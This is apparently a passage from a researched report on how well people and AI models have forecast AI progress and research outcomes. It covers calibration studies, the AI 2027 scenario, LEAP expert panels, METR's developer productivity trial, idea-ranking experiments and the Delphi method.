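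### Intervals drawn too narrow

People can be overconfident even when their middle forecast is good. Carlini (2025), a computer security researcher, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For most quantities, they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of the other entrants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest.

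No answer to that question falls inside more than half of the respondents' 90% ranges, so at least half of them will be wrong, when only a tenth should be. This let Carlini show that the group was overconfident without waiting for 2027. Respondents who were unsure could have answered "0 to 100%". Carlini found that ranges were too narrow on every subject, among both enthusiasts and sceptics. For example, a few respondents were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion.

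These were unpaid readers, who may have put little thought into their ranges. But Prieto found a similar problem on Metaculus, where money was at stake. When a forecast there was too optimistic, the true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th. Both groups' errors resemble those in the older experiments that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, so overconfident ranges are not unique to AI forecasting.

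Some ranges also went above known limits. A few AI Digest respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average of the maximum scores listed in the survey's notes for RE-Bench's seven tasks.

### AI 2027 and Todd's review

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within three years. The story includes many numerical predictions so that people can check it. In early 2026 the project estimated that the measurable parts of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the story's pace. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

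The 65% depends on how the writers weighted their predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the writers averaged within each category before combining the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%. The story also has no probabilities to score. The writers meant it as the most likely course of events, and its dates were earlier than their median, the date by which they thought such events had an even chance of happening. If events run behind the story, that therefore does not prove that their median was too early. They lengthened their timelines during 2025 and then shortened them, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they report another small move towards earlier dates.

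Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of forecasts and puts progress at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes that story one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

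Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that AI experts did better but were also too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. This conclusion suits Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and it comes from a review of selected forecasts, not a tournament. But Todd includes his own errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents had made more accurate forecasts for the same benchmark months before Todd.

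Most forecasters also expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and Todd says they were right. The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is therefore well supported for benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, but not for the economy as a whole.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

Todd made those forecasts as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The institute regularly surveys more than 300 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with about 60 superforecasters and over 1,000 members of the public, and publishes the exact rules for resolving each question.

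In August and September 2025, the institute asked the panel for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematics problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and that superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

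A year later, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that OpenAI showed the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up". According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), its agents found the solution in about 88 hours and a model took another 17 to produce a computer-checked proof. Two mathematicians, one of whom works for Anthropic, dispute the credit. They had worked on related problems for almost a year, but they had also used AI heavily.

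| Who | When | Forecast for AI solving a Millennium problem |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, in the fourth AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | January 2025 | Within 12 to 18 months |
| Median LEAP expert | Aug–Sept 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |

The wording differed, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Hassabis was talking about work with a team of mathematicians, and press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. So the forecast was right about the problem, off by about two months on the date, and wrong about the company.

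The panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a problem by 2040, which is compatible with thinking that AI would probably solve one in 2026 or else not for decades. The 2026 proof therefore doesn't show that the forecast was 14 years too slow. Once the question resolves, the forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16, the same as if the proof had come in 2039. One event also can't show that 60% was the wrong number, since things with a 60% chance usually happen.

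The panel's shorter-dated answers should be more informative about timing. If the panel's 10% by 2027 referred to the proof itself, and the probability was spread evenly over the period, it implied only about a 4% chance within the first year. But the panel may not have been forecasting the proof. The question resolves when the Clay Institute accepts a solution, and the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. A proof from September 2026 therefore cannot qualify before late 2028.

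One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, noticed this rule and explains his forecasts of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The 2% should earn a nearly perfect score. Someone who foresaw the proof but not the rule, and answered 90% for 2027, would score 0.81, which is very poor. Even the 2030 answer is uncertain, because the institute that awards the prize took more than seven years to award the only earlier one. The panel's numbers therefore mix forecasts about mathematics with forecasts about when a committee will award a prize, and nobody can now separate the two.

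Early results also give a biased picture of any set of long-range forecasts. Suppose a perfectly calibrated panel gives each of 100 events a 60% chance of happening within 15 years. If the 60 events that happen are spread evenly, four will happen in the first year. The record will then be four successes and no failures, because no event can fail until the 15 years are over, and the panel will look far too pessimistic. A fair test would compare the number of events so far with the number the panel expected by then.

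The proof is better evidence about the panel's reasons than about its probabilities. Many panelists who gave low probabilities wrote that the current kind of AI could not make deep conceptual breakthroughs, or that solving such a problem would take entirely new architectures. One domain expert thought that AI's new results would be very easy for top mathematicians. Those claims turned out to be wrong. Many panelists who gave high probabilities relied on Hassabis's statement, which the others tended to dismiss as corporate talk or not mention.

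*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. On this question, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less by 2040 and another quarter gave 81% or more, a spread that the median does not show.

### The panel's 2026 timelines and its critics

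In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

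Because the dates assume a condition that the experts gave an 80% chance, their answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), about 20% by 2039 and about 60% by 2065. This puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s.

In 2022, superforecasters were more sceptical than experts, but their dates are now slightly earlier than the experts'. Their views have also shifted more. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". The average rating rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public.

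Otherwise, the groups of specialists made similar forecasts. In the panel's first three rounds, only 7.8% of the comparisons between economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers showed a significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%.

Critics have criticised one of the panel's most quoted questions, which described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee. The question had no slower option. A member of the institute's team replied that the question was which scenario would best match events, so "slow" also covers less progress than it describes. That defence is reasonable, but a reader who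 sees that the average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow" could easily miss that the option includes slower progress.

The more serious fault was that the institute first reported a predicted share of votes as a probability. It had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, and it reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because someone certain that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" would answer 23% while seeing no chance that most people would agree progress had been rapid. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out.

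Good Judgment, which certifies superforecasters, has a similar complaint about a later round. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI beating them at forecasting than the full report did. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in whether AI can beat them.

### AI, the questions or the trends?

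Forecasts about AI were too low mainly on how well models would score and how much money they would earn. They were too high on public concern in 2025 and on several of the Metaculus measures, so the errors don't fit simple pessimism about AI, which should have made all the AI forecasts too low. The climate results also rule out a general tendency to expect too little of technology.

The choice of questions partly explains this. People build benchmarks from tasks that AI cannot yet do, companies then work to raise their scores, and the record score can never fall. Green hydrogen, by contrast, needs factories and cheap electricity, so a better design at one company does not change the average price within a year. An archive of mostly benchmark questions will therefore make forecasters look pessimistic, while one of questions about physical infrastructure may make the same people look optimistic.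 Forecasters still could have allowed for this, because they knew which benchmarks they were forecasting.

Neglect of trends explains more. It shows up in the written reasons for the Cybench forecasts, and trend extrapolation beat individuals in the 2022 tournament. Todd describes two subtler versions. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points. When a score has just gone from 2% to 4%, it is natural to expect 10% to become 12%. Todd says that going from 10% to 20% is the step of the same size. (On a scale of odds, which can never pass 100%, it is from 10% to about 18%.)

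Forecasters' use of trends doesn't explain every miss. In 2021 they had almost no published results on the MATH benchmark to extrapolate from, and in 2022 no AI system was close to winning a medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. In both cases they needed to predict that researchers would find better methods, and wide intervals would have helped them more than a different median.

Todd says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes, at the end of 2025. The panel as a whole seems to have adjusted more slowly. In its fourth round, which closed in December 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the round closed, though on a small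 set of problems. The following spring, the median expert predicted that the longest METR time horizon, at an 80% success rate, would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Three days before that survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

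## Experiments on predicting which research ideas will work

Tournament questions mostly ask what a whole field will achieve by some date, but a research manager more often has to choose between untried ideas. It is hard to judge from old forecasts how well people make that choice, because few laboratories record what they expected of each idea, and nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. Since 2025 several groups have tested this in experiments, mostly on AI research, where a trial takes weeks and gives a numerical result. AI researchers therefore get faster feedback than most experts, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, so one might expect them to predict well.

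### Forty-five pairs of ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, to predict which of two methods would do better. For example, a researcher might read about two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules and predict which succeeded more often. Each pair came from a published paper reporting results for both methods on at least three benchmarks. Wen and colleagues left the results out of the descriptions and counted the method that won on more benchmarks as the winner.

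Wen and colleagues chose five topics, such as reasoning and AI agents, and assigned each to a panel of five researchers with a relevant background. Of the 25 researchers, 68% had published on their topic. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair of ideas and wrote down a reason for each choice. Wen and colleagues then took the majority vote of each panel.

The panels picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), compared with an average of 50% for random guessing. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained for the task picked the winner in 29 (64.4%).

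With only 45 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 35% to 63% for the panels and 50% to 77% for the model. The model's seven-pair lead is only suggestive, because two equally skilled judges who made their mistakes independently would differ by at least that much about one time in six. The evidence that the panels did poorly is stronger. Panels that were normally right three times in four would get 22 or fewer pairs right in less than one test in a thousand.

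Two other figures are less favorable to the experts than they seem. On average, each researcher agreed with the panel's majority 75.1% of the time. But each person's own vote counts toward the majority, so five people voting by coin toss would agree with theirs 69% of the time. Wen and colleagues also calculated a best case for the experts by keeping only the most accurate researcher on each topic, which gave 60% accuracy. They chose these researchers after seeing the answers, though, and if five people judged nine pairs by coin toss, the most accurate of them would average about 69%. So the 60% is not evidence that even the best researchers had any skill at the task.

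This result may not generalise far. Nine minutes is much less than a researcher would spend before committing months of work, and the researchers were paid a flat fee rather than rewarded for accuracy. The 45 pairs also seem harder than average, since the model scored 77% on the full set of 1,585. Most importantly, someone had already thought every idea good enough to put in a paper, if only as a comparison. The experiment therefore did not test how well researchers recognise ideas that would never get that far, which may be much of a good supervisor's skill.

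Mathematical complexity seems to have misled the experts, but Wen and colleagues tested them for this only on pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had lost. People often chose that idea anyway, while the model usually did not. Using only such pairs is bound to make a preference for mathematics look bad, because it leaves out the pairs in which the same preference would have given the right answer. They tested the model on both kinds of pair. Its accuracy was 79.7% when the more mathematical idea won and 73.8% when it lost, so it also slightly favored mathematical ideas.

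### When guessing scores 25%

Language models often favour an option because of where it appears in the question. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues showed the model each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and gave credit only if it chose the right idea both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses separately each time would get credit for a quarter of the pairs (0.5 × 0.5) instead of half.

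More generally, if a model with no knowledge chooses the same idea both times on a share *c* of the pairs, it scores *c*/2.

| A model that knows nothing and | Consistent answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| always picks the idea shown first | 0% | 0% |
| guesses afresh each time | 50% | 25% |
| guesses once per pair and sticks to it | 100% | 50% |

Wen and colleagues write that leading models without special training did no better than random guessing. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored 51.9%, about twice what guessing afresh each time would score. If it gave consistent answers on 80% of the pairs, for instance, it was right on 65% of those. Its accuracy on the consistent pairs would be close to chance only if it was almost perfectly consistent. The models without special training may therefore have done better than this description suggests.

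The rule also puts the model at a disadvantage in the comparison with people. Each expert saw a pair only once, so an expert who guessed would score 50%. If Wen and colleagues also applied the rule to the 45 pairs, as seems likely, some of the model's 16 failures were split decisions. Giving half credit for those would make the model's score comparable to the experts' and widen its lead.

Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas, each labeled with the winner. Before answering, the system also searched for related papers published before June 2024, and every test pair included at least one idea published later. It scored 77% on the full set, with a margin of error of about two points. When they instead trained it on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to the right answer, it scored 48%. So the model could learn which ideas tend to win, but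 not by explaining its choices, which makes it less useful to a team that wants to fix a weak idea.

Authors also have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so a model that learns from published comparisons may partly be learning what authors like to report. Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and an established method. It got 21 right, or 63.6%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 78%. Even a predictor that weak could help a laboratory decide which experiment to run first. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the new ideas won, because if the established method won 21 of the 33 comparisons, always picking it would have been just as accurate.

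### A hundred hours per idea

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to test ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and 43 of them finished. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method itself.

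Experts in an earlier study had scored the ideas before anyone carried them out. In this study, 58 reviewers scored the finished work without knowing who or what had written each idea. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
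| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

On the effectiveness scale, 6 means noticeable improvements on some tests, 5 means mixed results, and 3 means no real improvement over existing methods. Reviewers had expected the AI's ideas to work reasonably well, but on average the ideas did not. The human ideas also had limited success, though reviewers had expected less of them.

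Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas had higher final scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. Treating all 181 reviews as independent makes the difference look significant, but they are not independent because each project received four or five. A funder who relied on the early scores would have chosen the AI ideas without getting better results.

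In their comments before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". They almost never mentioned missing comparisons with stronger methods, high computing costs, or whether a method would work on other problems. Reviewers raised these points much more often once they had seen the results.

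Some plans contained impractical steps. One of the AI's proposals called for a dataset that did not exist. Six others relied on people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. The plan to recruit native speakers of several languages had been a major reason for the reviewers' early excitement about one of the six. When Si and colleagues left these six ideas out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, so impractical plans explain only a small part of the drop.

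The early scores hardly predicted which ideas would do well. This is a more serious problem than a general tendency to overrate AI ideas, which could easily be corrected by subtracting a couple of points. For effectiveness, early and late scores correlated at 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For excitement, the correlation among the AI ideas was −0.32, so the ideas that reviewers found more exciting on paper tended to get lower excitement scores later.

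With 24 ideas, chance can easily produce a correlation of about 0.3 in either direction, so none of these figures differs clearly from zero, though a modest real link is still possible. Reviewers disagree with one another and the 43 researchers surely differed in skill, and both would make the measured correlation weaker than the true one. The ideas were also all of one kind, small enough to finish in three months. Reviewers might do better at telling a promising chip design from a hopeless one.

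### Eighty-eight experts and one result

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, ran an experiment to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. They also asked experts to forecast the result.

Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. Becker and colleagues described this experiment in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered them money for accurate forecasts.

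| | Change in time per task when programmers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would take 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 with it, but the economists had expected 61. METR (2026) reports a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time, which excludes every forecast in the table.

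Under the payment rule for most experts, a simple baseline forecast that AI would make no difference would have earned about $49, compared with about $18 for a forecast of 39% less time. The rule paid $50 × (1 − error²), with a minimum of zero, where the error was the gap between the forecast and the true ratio of time without AI to time with it. The true ratio was 1/1.19, or 0.84. A forecast of no difference is a ratio of 1, and a forecast of 39% less time is a ratio of 1/0.61, or 1.64.

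Two earlier experiments gave the experts some grounds for optimism. They found that AI cut programming time by 21% and 56%, and the forecasts fall between those figures. But those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server. The METR trial used old, complicated projects that the programmers knew well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they were most familiar with. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. If the experts based their forecasts on the earlier experiments, they took an outside view but chose the wrong reference class.

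The programmers were much better at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their time estimates correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. The students in Buehler's thesis study could likewise predict who would take longest. In both cases people were judging familiar work. Estimating the effect of a tool is harder, because it means comparing a task with a version of it that nobody carries out. Daily experience gives little practice at this, which may be why, even after the trial, the programmers still thought that AI had saved them time.

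All 88 experts were forecasting the same number, so their errors count as only one surprise. The experts may also have been partly wrong about timing. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

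In February 2026, METR explained why it considered these figures unreliable:

- **Refusals.** More programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI.
- **Withheld tasks.** Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take a person twenty.
- **Lower pay.** METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.
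- **Several jobs at once.** Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The refusals and withheld tasks probably removed the cases where AI helped most, so METR thinks its estimates understate the benefit. The experts' forecast of 38% lies at the very edge of the interval for the returning programmers. The experts may have been wrong about early 2025 but roughly right about 2026. METR can no longer easily test this with the same design, because too many programmers refuse to give up AI tools for half their work.

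### A small model and other fields

Several groups have followed Wen and colleagues in testing language models as predictors. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used the same swapped-order rule, under which guessing scores about 25%. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score, and used most of them to train a small language model. Training raised its score from 20% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5, which had no special training.

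The 77.1% overstates how well the model would forecast. Mule and colleagues put ideas from the same years into both the training pairs and the test pairs, so the model could learn, for example, which kinds of method were winning in 2021 and apply this to other ideas from 2021. A forecaster working in 2020 would not have had that information.

They also built a harder test of 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, using papers from 2024 onwards. The best versions of their model scored 46–49% on it, and GPT-5 scored 46%. On the main test, the trained models gave the same answer in both orders on more than 85% of the pairs. A model that guessed with that consistency would score about 43% or more, so if the trained models were as consistent on the harder test, their scores may reflect little skill.

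One version scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' own test pairs, some ten points below their much larger system. This is better evidence that the training carries over to new material. But this version often gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates. A new method usually beats the older ones in the paper that introduces it, so a model that can guess which idea is newer will often pick the winner without judging whether it is good. Wen and colleagues checked their own system for this and found that its accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer.

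### Forecasting discoveries

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on a broader range of predictions. They collected 4,760 scientific advances that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026, in fields from biology to physics, and asked the models whether each would happen, by what method and when.

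The models did well at identifying which method had worked. GPT-5.4, the best of them, picked the right one from four options 79.2% of the time. They did badly at predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date. No model scored above 52.6% on those questions, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. The models were also overconfident.

Part of this contrast comes from how Wu and colleagues wrote the questions. They made the ones with the answer "no" by altering descriptions of real advances, rather than by describing failed research projects. In one true version, a new type of drug strengthens morphine's painkilling effect in mice without worsening its side effects. In the altered version, the drug does not strengthen the effect. To tell the two apart, a forecaster has to guess a detail of one experiment, which is a different skill from judging whether a project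 will succeed.

The models also dated advances too late on average, with a median error of more than two years for the worst of them. This finding is also skewed, because the collection included only advances that had happened by March 2026. Any prediction after that date counted as too late, while advances that the models had expected by then but that hadn't happened were left out. The same distortion makes a well-calibrated panel look too pessimistic in its early years. Wu and colleagues also asked about one advance that had not yet happened. In April 2026, the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, was 79.6%, and they asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

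A study by Wu and colleagues, in which people seemed to do better than GPT-4o, is weak evidence about how people compare with the models of late 2026, and it doesn't outweigh the poor results of Wen and colleagues' panels. Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o the same background documents on 100 advances in AI. The people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5%. However, the people answered after many of the events had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, but this can't remove everything they had learned in the meantime. GPT-4o's knowledge ended in October 2023, earlier than that of any other model in the study.

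### Agreeing with experts

Researchers can also use a model to judge proposals, but there may be no outcome to check its judgments against. They often score such a model by how closely it agrees with experts.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, leaving out the results. They asked 12 models whether each proposal's experiments could properly test its claim, and compared the answers with the conference reviewers' soundness scores. On average, the models approved 74.0% of the proposals that reviewers had rated low. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of those proposals, but they also recognised only 36.2% of the sound ones, down from 91.8%.

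The strict instruction made the models reject more proposals but did not make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The average of their success rates on the two kinds was 59% with the ordinary instruction and 58% with the strict one, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.4 did best with the ordinary instruction, at about 70%, but rejected every proposal when told to be strict. It could recognise gross errors, though. When Ho and colleagues inserted a severe mismatch between the claim and the experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

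The conference reviewers had seen each paper's results, which may have influenced their view of the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers considered unsound. So the models are more lenient than experts, but nobody has shown that the experts were right. Soundness also does not predict success, since a well-designed experiment may show that an idea does not work.

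*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share the preferences of AI safety researchers. The researchers rated proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and that nobody carried out. At first they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers talk through their disagreements in pairs, and kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about. These judgements matched those of researchers outside the conversation 68% of the time. Some of the early disagreement had come from simple misreadings, which a conversation can correct. Finally, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals with widely different scores, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%.

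The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Most of the others were close to 50%, with a margin of about ten points either way. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because Baig and colleagues had selected pairs for which people had strong preferences, and the people, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals.

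The meaning of a low score on such a test depends on whether the experts are right. Wen and colleagues' panels picked the idea that worked better in 49% of pairs, so a model that predicted every outcome correctly would agree with them only 49% of the time. If safety researchers are no better than those panels at predicting which ideas will work, training a model to score well on TASTE would teach it to repeat their mistakes.

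Baig and colleagues use agreement because, for some questions, there is little else to use. Much safety research concerns risks from systems that nobody has built yet, so no experiment can show which proposal was better. Citations are a possible substitute, since they at least come after the work is done. *TastyBench* reports that models near the frontier did badly at predicting which papers would gather citations fastest, but it also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of a good project.

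For ideas that people can try, a better test would have experts and models predict the results of the same untried ideas, and then have somebody carry them out. The test would need about 150 ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one between 49% and 64%. Each idea took Si and colleagues' researchers 103 hours, so 150 would take more than 15,000 hours, or nearly eight years of full-time work for one person. Si and colleagues hoped AI agents would eventually do this work, but judged the agents of 2025 too unreliable. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed most four-to-eight-hour research tasks when working unaided, so they probably can't complete hundred-hour projects yet.

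## Asking, combining and correcting expert forecasts

Until somebody runs such a test, development programmes will keep relying on people's forecasts. A manager can improve these forecasts by changing how people give them and by correcting the results afterwards.

### Writing the question

Suppose a programme is developing an accelerator, a chip that speeds up AI calculations. Nobody can score an answer to "When will it be ready?" A better question would be "Will a chip from our production line run the agreed test program at the agreed speed, on less than 300 watts, by 31 December 2028, according to the test laboratory?" This specifies the result, the deadline and who decides. To find gaps in the wording, the organiser can ask two people to rule on a hypothetical borderline case, such as a chip that reaches the speed for ten minutes and then overheats. If they disagree, the question needs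 more detail.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, advise wording questions in a balanced way, with short definitions and no emotive or irrelevant detail. They also suggest asking for frequencies instead of probabilities, as in "Of 100 programmes like this one, how many would succeed?"

Wording alone has moved AI researchers' forecast dates by decades, so it is worth asking half the panel for a date and the other half for a probability, as AI Impacts did. If the first half's median date for a 50% chance is December 2028 but the second half gives only a 30% chance by then, the organiser should report both answers, because averaging them would hide how unsure the panel is.

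Sarma and colleagues point out that decision makers can learn little from a bare probability about whether their own actions would change it. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how likely a programme is to succeed on its present budget and on twice that budget. But the programme will get only one of the two budgets, so nobody can score the forecast for the other.

### The Delphi method

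In a meeting, people tend to defer to whoever is most senior or talks the most. The Delphi method avoids this by keeping the experts apart. As Dalkey recounts in *The Delphi Method* (1969), he and Olaf Helmer introduced its central idea at RAND in 1953, which was to question experts repeatedly and tell them in between what the others had said. A typical exercise runs as follows:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately.
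2. The organiser sends everyone the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, without names.
3. The experts answer again, and anyone outside that range either revises their answer or defends it.
4. The organiser circulates the arguments, asks for final answers and takes the median.

The version in Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) uses four questionnaires.

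In one RAND experiment, ten graduate students answered 20 factual questions in two groups of five. One group used discussion and the other used questionnaires, and they swapped methods partway through. The questionnaire answer was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion answer on 7, but a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in four. The questions were also very different from technology forecasts. A typical one in RAND's experiments was how many telephones were in use in Africa. In a more relevant study that Dalkey also describes, students forecast 16 economic indices, and Delphi forecasts were more accurate than the students' ordinary methods on 13 and less accurate on 2.

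Rowe and Wright counted five published studies in which Delphi panels did better than ordinary discussion groups and one in which they did worse. They counted 12 in which the panels did better than a plain average of answers from people who never interacted, and two in which the panels did worse. These counts don't show how large the benefit was, and many of the studies used students and a simplified procedure. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment*, published by RAND in 1974, was much harsher and called the conventional method "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated".

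Delphi may work because panel members exchange reasons. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright showed some people the group's average, some people other members' reasons, and some people nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their answers least often, but their changes improved accuracy the most. Those who saw averages changed their answers more but did not tend to become more accurate. A panel can therefore converge on a wrong answer, so an organiser should not keep adding rounds until everyone agrees. Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 experts from different specialities, about three rounds, and written reasons from everyone.

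Newer protocols often let experts talk to each other. In one called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then privately estimate again. An older method, the nominal group technique, follows much the same pattern. Rowe and Wright found that it was more accurate than Delphi in two studies, less accurate in one, and not notably different in three. Delphi is cheaper because nobody has to meet.

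### Medians, weights and training

If five experts expect a chip in 20, 24, 28, 36 and 120 months, their mean is about 46 months and their median is 28. One unusual answer can shift the mean far, so organisers usually prefer the median. Dalkey notes that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel's answers. Taking medians also improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament.

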